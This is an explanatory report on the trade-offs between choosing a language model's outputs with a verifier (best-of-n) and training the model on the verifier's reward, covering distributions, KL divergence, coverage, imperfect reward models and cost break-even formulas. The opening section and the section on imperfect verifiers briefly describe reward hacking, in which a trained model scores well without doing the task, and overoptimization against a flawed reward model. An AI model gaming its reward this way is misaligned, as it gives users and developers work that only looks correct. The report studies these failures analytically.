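# Selecting a model's outputs with a verifier or training the model on the verifier's reward: costs and safety

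## Choosing good outputs or training the model to produce them

A language model writes a reply by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so repeating a request can produce different replies, some right and some wrong. When a developer has a way to tell which are right, such as tests for a computer program or an answer key for a mathematics problem, they can use it in two ways. The first is to generate many replies to every query and keep the best one, for as long as the model is in use. The second is to use the scores to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until it tends to produce good replies on the first attempt.

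The *generator* is the model that produces candidate replies, and the *verifier* is whatever scores them. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) count both reward models and simple checkers, such as unit tests, as verifiers. A reward model is a neural network that estimates how good a reply is.

Selection takes more compute per query, because the generator has to write many replies for each one the user sees. Training moves most of that compute into a single run, but it changes the model. This may make the model harder to trust, because a model trained on a score can learn to score well without doing the task the score is meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

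### Sixteen programs, one kept

A small programming problem illustrates the difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with unit tests. A unit test runs a program on an input and checks the result against the known correct answer. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. Positions count from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. A program that counts from one would check 8 and 1 instead, and return 1 because 8 is even.

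The largest Codex model passed the tests for this problem with probability 0.17 on a single attempt. A current model would solve the problem almost every time, but a low pass rate makes the arithmetic easy to see.

Draw sixteen programs and run the tests on all of them. The chance that all sixteen fail is 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. So about 95% of the time at least one program passes, and typically two or three do. Return one of those and throw the rest away. This is *best-of-n* with n = 16. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the rule as

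$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} V(x, y_i)$$

where x is the query, the y's are the candidates and V is the verifier's score. Tests that only pass or fail a program leave several candidates tied at the top, and any of them will do.

The generator is unchanged, so someone who brings the same problem tomorrow has the same 17% chance per attempt and needs another batch of programs. The developer can reduce the number of attempts by stopping at the first program that passes. The expected number is then one divided by the pass rate, as Dai and Du note, or about six here. But this number rises quickly with difficulty. Another HumanEval problem, which asks for a function to undo a simple scrambling of text, had a pass rate of 0.5%. It would take 200 attempts on average, and a batch of sixteen would contain a correct program only about 8% of the time.

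The usual measure of what repeated sampling can reach is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem. For the list problem pass@1 is 0.17 and pass@16 is about 0.95. In practice nobody knows the true pass rate, and putting an estimate of it into the formula used above gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and worked out the chance that k programs picked at random from the 200 would include at least one of the c:

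$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then averaged over all the problems. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

That second figure assumes an ideal verifier, because the same tests are used to choose a sample and to grade it. A programmer who wants a line of code completed usually has no tests, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing from the hundred samples by the generator's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability it gave to the tokens. Codex-S, a version with extra fine-tuning on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, 44.5% when the sample was chosen by confidence and 77.5% when it was chosen by the tests. Confidence, the weaker verifier, gave about a sixth of the improvement that the tests gave.

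Selection also depends on variety in the outputs, because sixteen copies of the same wrong program are no more useful than one. Developers can increase variety by raising the sampling temperature. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts.

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, whereas in *search* the scores of earlier attempts guide later ones. Beam search extends only the most promising partial replies, and tree search can also return to a branch it had left. This avoids using computation to finish replies that went wrong in the first few lines. But it requires a verifier that can score unfinished work, and unit tests can't be run on half a program. For the list problem, a search would have to use a learned verifier for fragments or revise complete programs based on the tests they failed.

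### Feeding the winners back

Suppose three of the sixteen programs pass and the developer saves them. The developer does the same for thousands of other problems, then fine-tunes the generator on the saved programs, adjusting its weights to make them more probable. This is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the steps as generating completions, scoring them, and running ordinary fine-tuning on the top ones. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more completions per query.

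Best-of-n generates several outputs, scores them and selects the best. Training can add one more step, updating the model on the selected outputs. Lambert treats the two methods as close relatives that share a generate-and-score procedure and differ only in whether the model's weights are then updated. A company that logs the selected outputs of its best-of-n service therefore already has a training set, even if it didn't intend to build one.

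With a pass-or-fail verifier, the fine-tuned model imitates the original generator conditioned on passing, because, as Dai and Du show, the accepted programs are exact samples from that distribution. The model learns to produce in one draw what used to take about six. But each problem contributes only as many examples as it has passing programs. If the developer pools every passing program, a problem with a 90% pass rate supplies about fourteen examples from each batch of sixteen, the list problem supplies about three, and the text-scrambling problem nearly always supplies none. Keeping one passing program per problem gives the first two equal weight but doesn't help with the third.

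*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, makes use of the failures as well. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, describes a cycle in which the model samples several answers to each question, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and the weights take a small step towards the correct ones. Then the cycle repeats with the updated model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the details for its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm draws a group of sixteen outputs per question and turns each reward r into an *advantage* A, which measures how far that output did better or worse than the rest of its group:

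$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

In the list problem, three programs have reward 1 and thirteen have reward 0, so the mean is about 0.19 and the standard deviation about 0.39. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of about +2.1 and each failing one about −0.5. The update makes the tokens of passing programs more likely and those of failing programs less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

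If all sixteen programs pass, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the batch teaches nothing. The text-scrambling problem would end that way about 92% of the time. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers first filter their problems and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. (The list problem, at 17%, would just miss the cut.)

A real run repeats the step on a much larger scale. Lambert describes RLVR as making hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and the run went through its questions only 1.6 times, but it still made 10,400 updates on 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies also grew much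 longer as it learned to check and revise its reasoning before answering. The trained model does some of the work within one attempt that selection spreads over many, so each reply takes more compute than one from the base model.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way to *amortize* selection: the developer searches during training so that later queries need less search. Beren Millidge's 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, uses the same word to draw a more general distinction. A direct optimizer works out its response to each new situation by comparing options against a goal, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping from situations to solutions. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one arrives at the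 best prediction its training data support, which may not be the best solution.

Best-of-n optimizes directly against the verifier by selecting among proposals from a generator that is itself amortized. RLVR amortizes the selection too, by training the model to produce outputs that the verifier rewards. Best-of-n therefore needs the verifier on every query, whereas a model trained by RLVR can answer without it. If the developer later decides that programs must also run quickly, best-of-n can use the new test right away, but the trained model needs another training run.

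Millidge leaned towards thinking that amortized systems are safer, because a direct optimizer with enough computation can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. This is less of a concern for best-of-16 selection, a weak direct optimizer that can only return something the generator was already fairly likely to write.

Most strong systems mix the two. A familiar example is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search guided by the network's estimates then runs 1,600 simulations from that position and produces better move probabilities than the network did. This search is direct optimization. Training is the amortized part, and it adjusts the network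 until its first suggestions resemble the search's results. The improved network is then used in the search, and each round makes the whole system slightly stronger (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues measured the network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network simply played the move it gave the highest probability and rated 3,055. Training had brought it close to the 3,144 of the 2015 AlphaGo, which had needed tree search to beat the European champion. With search, the new network rated 5,185, high enough that the network alone would almost never win a game against it. Training had not made search redundant, even in Go, where determining the winner takes almost no computation.

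### What "unchanged" means

An *unchanged generator* is a model that has not been trained on the scores of the verifier in question. It may have been trained on other rewards, as nearly all generators in use have been. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into three methods: fine-tuning on example replies, fine-tuning on human preferences (often through a reward model) and RLVR. A commercial model has usually been through all three before anyone runs best-of-n on it.

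Codex comes close to a clean case, because it learned by predicting the text of public code and no verifier scored its attempts during training. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, is far from one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists its four training stages: fine-tuning on a small set of worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, rejection sampling and fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports rewards for correct answers, correct formatting and keeping to one language. Two reward models added scores, one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe.

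A developer who runs best-of-16 on DeepSeek-R1 with a new set of unit tests does not change the model, so whatever the developer already knew about it still holds. But DeepSeek trained the model at length on tests for other programs, and any habits it picked up there, including bad ones, will show up among the sixteen candidates.

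## What best-of-n selection achieves in theory, and what copying it into the weights requires

Best-of-n leaves the generator's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of the replies that users see. The new distribution has an exact formula, which shows how much n samples can improve a reply and gives training a definite target to copy.

### The distribution of the winning output

Suppose every output has a different score. Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y in a single draw, F(y) the probability that a draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y) to the power n. It scores strictly lower with probability F⁻(y) to the power n. Subtracting leaves the probability that the winner is y itself:

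$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, wrote the same distribution as a reweighting of the generator:

$$\pi_n(y) = \pi(y) \, F(y)^{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)} \right]^{i-1}$$

The factor F(y)^(n−1) is tiny for outputs that beat few others. The sum corrects for drawing the same output more than once, and it lies between 1 and n. So best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before.

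The formula is simplest for the worst output. Nothing scores below it, so F⁻ is zero and F is the output's own probability p. Best-of-n returns the worst output only when all n draws produce it, so its probability falls from p to pⁿ. If a generator writes its worst output half the time, best-of-16 returns it on average once in 65,536 queries.

Good outputs gain more slowly than bad ones disappear. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, used a toy generator with three possible outputs, which it writes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Putting these into the formula gives:

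| n | Worst output | Middle output | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

With two draws the middle output actually becomes more common, since it mostly replaces the worst one.

A pass-or-fail verifier produces ties, but the same reasoning works if all failures count as one bad output. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, best-of-16 with a perfect verifier solves it about 56% of the time. It takes 45 samples to reach 90% and 90 samples to reach 99%.

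### Win rate and distance from the generator

Researchers usually describe the effect of selection with two numbers. One is the *win rate*, the probability that the selected output outscores a single fresh draw from the generator, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n takes n draws and its opponent takes one. Each of these n+1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). For n = 16, that is 16/17, or about 94%.

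Ties lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues proved that n/(n+1) is an upper bound. On the 5% problem, best-of-16 has a win rate of only about 75%, because often both answers fail and tie. The verifier also determines which answer wins, so a high win rate means high scores, not necessarily good answers.

The other number is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. A small value suggests that the generator's other abilities have largely survived. If the generator almost never writes the same thing twice, each output becomes about n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the logarithm of that is log n + (n−1) log F(y). For the winner of n draws, log F(y) averages −1/n. This gives the standard formula:

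$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, which means the returned output is typically about six times as likely under best-of-n selection as under the generator.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact for any generator. Their counterexample is a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, scored by a verifier that prefers 1. Selection can at most make 1 certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Similarly, the true divergence in the 5% problem is about 1.01 nats at n = 16 and can never exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats.

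The formula is accurate when n is small compared with the number of different replies the generator might plausibly write, which is often the case for long, open-ended replies. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", it was already inaccurate at around twenty samples. The formula overestimates how far best-of-n drifts, so the actual trade-off between score and drift is at least as good as papers using the formula reported.

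For large n, the formula implies that reaching a given KL divergence takes about e to the power KL+1 samples, which is about 54 for 3 nats, 400 for 5 nats, 60,000 for 10 nats and 1.3 billion for 20 nats. These are minimum numbers because the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports a proof that the gain in expected score can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. By that limit, doubling the largest gain possible with best-of-16 would take about 4,200 samples.

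Training has no such ceiling, which matters for both safety and cost. Each update starts from the previous update's model, so the changes accumulate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning updates when there was no KL penalty. But reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the score, so a trained model that has moved 20 nats may not have improved as much as best-of-n would with a billion samples.

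### The target of reinforcement learning

Developers often add a penalty for drift to the training objective. If r(y) is the verifier's score and q is the distribution of the trained model, *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning looks for the q that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where β sets the price of moving away from the original generator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best q. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(q(y)/π(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for q gives

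$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of training is therefore the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score. A small β makes the reweighting severe, and a large β leaves the generator nearly as it was.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, this target closely resembles best-of-n. It multiplies the odds of passing by e to the power 1/β and does not change the relative probabilities of the passing programs. Setting β to 0.314 multiplies the odds by about 24, which raises a 5% pass rate to 56%, the same as best-of-16. The match holds only at that pass rate. From a 17% pass rate, the same β reaches 83% and best-of-16 reaches 95%. From a 0.5% pass rate, the same β reaches 11% and best-of-16 reaches 8%.

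The difference is bigger with graded scores, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, while the exponential uses the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and one output scores 1 point more than another. The exponential raises the higher-scoring output's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 22,000, but if the gap is only 0.01 points, the factor is 1.1. Best-of-n treats the two cases identically, and it never raises an output's probability more than n-fold.

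Sessa and colleagues found that, apart from the correction for repeated draws, best-of-n is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective when the reward is log F(y), the logarithm of the output's rank among the generator's own outputs, and β is 1/(n−1). Increasing n is therefore equivalent to reducing the penalty for drift. The logarithm also explains the pattern in the table above, because a terrible rank lowers the reward much more than an excellent rank raises it.

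For the original score r(y), Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum assign different probabilities in the three-output example but have almost identical win rates at a given KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a proof that the two distributions become equivalent in the limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calculates the distance between them per token for very long outputs, when the number of samples grows exponentially with length.

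Selection can also approximate the exponential target, q*. Dai and Du describe a version that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e to the power r(y)/β, and that converges to q* as n grows. A developer can therefore use either selection or training to pursue either distribution, though the two methods differ in how closely they approach it and what they require.

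### Training a model to imitate the winner

*Best-of-n distillation* trains a model so that one sample from it resembles the winner of n samples from the original generator. The objective in *BOND* is a weighted sum of two KL divergences:

$$(1-w) \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, q) + w \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

The forward term, KL(πₙ‖q), penalizes the model for giving low probability to outputs that best-of-n would return. Minimizing it amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n. The backward term, KL(q‖πₙ), penalizes the model for producing outputs that best-of-n would rarely return. Minimizing it is reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with log F(y) as the reward. The trainer can estimate F(y) by drawing a few outputs from the original generator and counting how many the new sample matches or beats.

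Best-of-n is hard to distill directly when n is large. Every training example for the forward term requires n draws, and raising the estimate of F(y) to a high power magnifies small errors in it. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as taking the best of four from the original, so a model that has copied best-of-2 perfectly can serve as the generator for another round, and twenty perfect rounds would reproduce best-of-1,048,576.

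Their practical algorithm needs only three samples per prompt at each update, one from the model in training and two from an *anchor*, a slowly moving average of the model's earlier weights. The model learns to imitate the better of the two anchor samples. Its own sample is penalized if it scores below both anchor samples, and otherwise gets no reward or penalty. Google DeepMind used the algorithm to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

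Training avoids the exponential compute that selection requires because each round of distillation builds on the gains of the last, while best-of-n starts from the original generator on every query. But the gains multiply across rounds only if each round accurately copies the effect of selection into the weights.

### Where the copy falls short

The formulas so far let q be any distribution, but a real model has a fixed number of weights and does limited computation per token, so some selection can't be trained into its weights. For example, each query might contain a random prefix and ask for the four-digit code that, when appended to the prefix, produces a given cryptographic hash. A generator that guesses at random finds the code after 10,000 attempts on average, and each guess is easy to check. Fine-tuning won't teach it to write the code immediately, because nobody knows a shortcut from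 the hash to the code.

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares fine-tuning on good outputs with best-of-n using a learned reward model, for a model that generates strings of bits. When the model can represent the target, meaning it could produce a good answer directly, fine-tuning is better because it handles long responses better. When it can't, best-of-n can be better, depending on what the model fails to represent. Bit strings are very different from ordinary language, but the condition is still useful.

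A second source of error is the choice of training prompts. The theory defines a separate target for every prompt, but Beirami and colleagues note that developers can only optimize an average over the prompts they have. Best-of-n applies the verifier to the user's own query, whereas a trained model has to generalize from its training prompts, and the formulas don't guarantee that it will.

The subtlest failure is loss of diversity, which the target doesn't require. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the ideal distribution keeps all correct solutions in their original proportions relative to one another. But without a drift penalty, a model that always writes the same correct program earns as much reward as one that writes twenty different correct programs. The penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. Dai and Du show that maximizing the KL-regularized objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(q‖q*),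 which penalizes bad outputs but only weakly penalizes omitting good ones. A model that can't match the target exactly may therefore produce only a few of the solutions.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing that researchers see in RLVR to this direction. The forward direction would preserve more variety, but it needs samples from the target distribution, which the paper calls intractable to obtain. Best-of-n distillation produces these samples by selection, so its forward term works against the narrowing. However, this term may also lead a model with limited capacity to spread its probability too widely and include some failures.

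How much a drift penalty helps depends on the model and the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, without a penalty, diversity keeps falling during training, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training problems. This trade-off is worthwhile when the original model is already capable, but not when it is weak and needs to change.

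*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared penalties for moving away from the original model with rehearsal of correct solutions found earlier in training, using a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93 on the paper's measure, against 0.56 for rehearsal, and pass@8 was slightly higher (0.83 against 0.80). The original model's solutions to PantryPlan were already varied, so staying close to it preserved that variety. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 0.21, while rehearsal reached 0.82.

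Lost diversity matters most to a developer who wants to run best-of-n on the trained model. That developer can train the model for selection from the start. Dai and Du describe a method whose training objective scores the winner of n samples instead of each sample separately. Only one of the n samples has to be good, so the samples can take different approaches.

### Coverage

Selection can only return what the generator wrote, and best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely. If the generator produces a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a thousand queries, even with a perfect verifier. Researchers use the term *coverage* for how much probability the generator gives to the desired outputs.

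Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by comparing the generator π with some better distribution ρ that one would like to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[ \frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} \right]$$

A low value of C means good coverage. If ρ is the generator restricted to correct answers, C is one divided by the pass rate, so it is 20 for a problem with a 5% pass rate and 200 for one with a 0.5% pass rate. Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if the better distribution makes some outputs M times as likely as the generator does, any method that only samples and scores outputs can need roughly M samples to match it in the worst case, however it chooses among them.

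Training also starts from the generator's own samples, so it has the same problem at first, but it can improve the generator in stages. If the verifier gives partial credit, training can make mediocre proofs common, then decent ones, and eventually produce the brilliant one at a reasonable rate. If the verifier only passes or fails proofs and none pass, any progress has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

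### Selection with an imperfect verifier

More samples always help when the verifier is perfect. But a learned reward model makes mistakes, and drawing more samples makes selection more likely to return an output that it overrates. Suppose one output in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly gives the top score. The reward model still looks excellent on the generator's ordinary outputs. Best-of-16 returns the nonsense in 0.16% of queries, but best-of-10,000 returns it in 63%. Training on the same scores can also favor outputs that the reward model overrates.

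Huang and colleagues worked out what this costs. They measure the reward model's error as ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true quality on outputs drawn from the generator. They measure performance as the shortfall in average true quality compared with the better distribution ρ. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of the square root of Cε². For best-of-n, if true quality runs from 0 to 1 and constants and logarithms are left out, the shortfall is at most

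$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n \, \varepsilon^2}$$

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output but also more likely to contain one that the reward model overrates. The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about the cube root of Cε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that means about 100 samples and a shortfall of around 0.1, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 0.03 on the same rough scale. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where no choice of n does better, so a tighter proof couldn't close this gap in general.

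They argue that the problem arises because n sets both the number of candidates and how heavily the method relies on the score. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It accepts a candidate with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an extreme score adds only limited extra weight. The method attains the theoretical minimum up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as the number of samples increases, although it needs somewhat more of them. Training towards the exponential target of KL-regularized reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because that target can miss the minimum whatever the value of β.

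However, best-of-n does reach the minimum, up to a logarithmic factor, if the ratio ρ(y)/π(y) has a modest maximum as well as a modest average. This happens when answers are either right or wrong, because restricting the generator to correct answers multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor. With unit tests and answer keys, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore about as good as any method can be.

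Sriraman and Block (Block also worked on the earlier paper) dispute that best-of-n is suboptimal even when quality is a matter of degree. They object to the measures behind that claim. Doubling every score, for example, would change the squared error but not which output wins. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of replies, and often evaluate the results in the same way. So Sriraman and Block measure the reward model by how often it picks the worse of two typical outputs, and performance by win rate. They prove that, on these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. They add that tuned best-of-n mostly did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

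Both sets of theorems are correct, but one concerns average true quality and the other concerns win rate. The earlier paper's bad cases for best-of-n depend on rare outputs with very high true quality, which contribute a lot to an average and almost nothing to a win rate. Win rate seems the better measure for choosing between two summaries, where there may be no meaningful number for how good each one is. It is a poor measure where a few outputs matter far more than the rest, because it counts a disastrous reply and a slightly clumsy one equally as losses.

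Nobody in this dispute defends simply raising n. Sriraman and Block find that the harm from a flawed reward model can still grow with the number of samples. They propose a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism, which is to draw a large batch and return a random member of its highest-scoring fraction. With 1,600 samples and a fraction of one sixteenth, the choice is random among the 100 highest-scoring samples. With the fraction fixed, drawing more samples makes the cutoff more accurate without making the selection more extreme. The developer still has to choose the fraction, and the right choice depends on how often the reward model is wrong.

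## Cost models: when training pays back

This report has so far counted the samples selection needs, but samples cost developers money and take computing time. The *break-even volume* is the number of queries at which selection and training have the same total cost.

### The formula and an example

Let T be the cost of training, g the cost of generating one sample, v the cost of checking it, and c the trained model's cost per query. Best-of-n costs n(g + v) per query, so the trained model saves n(g + v) − c each time. Training has paid for itself after

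$$N^* = \frac{T}{n(g+v) - c}$$

queries.

Suppose a company's coding assistant uses best-of-16. Each program costs $0.02 to generate and $0.002 to test, so a query costs 16 × $0.022, or $0.352. For $50,000, the company could train a model that does equally well in one attempt, without tests, at $0.02 per query. This would save $0.332 per query, so training would break even after about 150,000 queries, when each option would have cost about $53,000. After a million queries, selection would have cost $352,000 and training $70,000.

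The comparison is fair only if both options give equally good answers, so n has to be the number of samples that best-of-n needs to match the trained model. This may not be the number the company uses today. The table shows how the result depends on n and the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Saving per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.332 | 150,000 |
| Best-of-4 matches the trained model | $0.068 | 740,000 |
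| Only best-of-64 matches it | $1.388 | 36,000 |
| Checks are free | $0.300 | 170,000 |
| The trained model's replies are 4 times as long | $0.272 | 180,000 |
| The trained model's replies are 15 times as long | $0.052 | 960,000 |

The value of n matters most, and it depends on how much training raises the pass rate. On a problem with a 5% pass rate, training that raises the rate to 56% replaces 16 samples, while training that raises it to 99% replaces 90. Training costs the same in either case, so the larger gain would lower the break-even volume to about 26,000.

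A trained model can answer without checks, but training it requires them, so expensive checks favor training less than they might seem to. Suppose the company's run drew a million outputs, and the $50,000 consisted of $20,000 for generating them, $2,000 for testing them and $28,000 for updating the weights. If each check cost $0.20 instead of $0.002, best-of-16 would cost $3.52 per query, training would cost $248,000, and the break-even volume would be 71,000 queries. Leaving the training cost at $50,000 would wrongly put that volume at 14,000. However expensive the checks become, the break-even volume can't fall below 62,500, which is the million checks in training divided by the 16 that selection needs per query.

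Reinforcement learning often makes replies longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and longer replies cost more. In the example, training never pays back if the trained model's replies are about 18 times as long as the original model's, because one reply then costs as much as the whole batch of sixteen.

The formula also doesn't account for how long the company has to reach the break-even volume. Over a year, 150,000 queries is about 410 a day. If the company expects to replace the model after a month, it needs about 5,000 a day. A new base model or a new set of tests usually means paying for training again. Only queries that would otherwise need selection count towards the total, so a service with 5,000 queries a day, of which 4,500 are easy enough for one attempt, would take ten months to break even.

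### Counting operations instead of dollars

Prices change quickly, so researchers often count arithmetic operations instead. By the usual approximation, a model with P parameters uses 2P operations for each token it generates and 6P for each token it trains on.

Reinforcement learning generates each token and then trains on it, which takes 8P operations per token, four times as many as generation alone. If all replies are equally long, a run with S outputs therefore takes as much compute as generating 4S replies. Ignoring the compute used for checking, the run breaks even with best-of-n after 4S/(n−1) queries. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million outputs, so a run of that size would break even with best-of-16 after about 1.4 million queries. If replies during and after training were four times as long as the original model's, it would break even after about 7 million queries.

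Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used the same approximations to study a different trade. They asked whether a developer with extra computation should pretrain a larger model or sample more from a smaller one. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data. Both its pretraining and its use then cost M times as much. Let D_pre be the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime. For the smaller model to use the same total, its inference can grow by a factor k, where

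$$6PD_{\text{pre}} + k \cdot 2PD_{\text{inf}} = M\,(6PD_{\text{pre}} + 2PD_{\text{inf}})$$

Solving for k gives

$$k = M + 3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}$$

The first term is there because the larger model costs M times as much to run. The second is the saving on pretraining, spread over all the tokens the model will ever generate. For M = 14, the smaller model's allowance at the three ratios that Snell and colleagues used is:

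| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Inference allowance, k |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

Snell and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They compared a Google model called PaLM 2-S*, given extra sampling, with a version about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model either revised its own answers, which it had been fine-tuned to do, or used a search guided by a learned verifier that scored each step. Extra sampling generally did better on easy and medium problems, and when the model would generate few tokens over its lifetime. The larger model did better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. Snell and colleagues chose the sampling strategy for each problem by its difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 samples per problem, and they left the compute for those samples out of the comparison.

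The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. It also compares sampling with using a larger model, not with training on a verifier's scores, and the two comparisons give different results at high query volume. A larger model uses more compute on every query, so for the same total compute, the smaller model can always generate at least 14 samples for each of the larger model's answers, however many queries there are. Training on a verifier's scores doesn't change the model's size. As the number of queries grows, the training compute per query shrinks towards zero, so for the same total compute, selection can use little more than one sample for each of the trained model's answers, unless those answers are longer than the samples.

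### How much sampling replaces how much training

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a more general estimate. It uses figures that Villalobos and Atkinson compiled in 2023 for how far developers can cut training compute and make up for it with inference compute. With repeated sampling, when checking the samples takes few resources, developers could cut training compute a thousandfold by using a million times as much inference compute, which is a hundredfold increase for each tenfold cut. When checking takes many resources, they could cut training compute at most tenfold, and doing so required about 28 times as much inference compute. As a rough average over many techniques, Epoch AI assumes that a tenfold increase in inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

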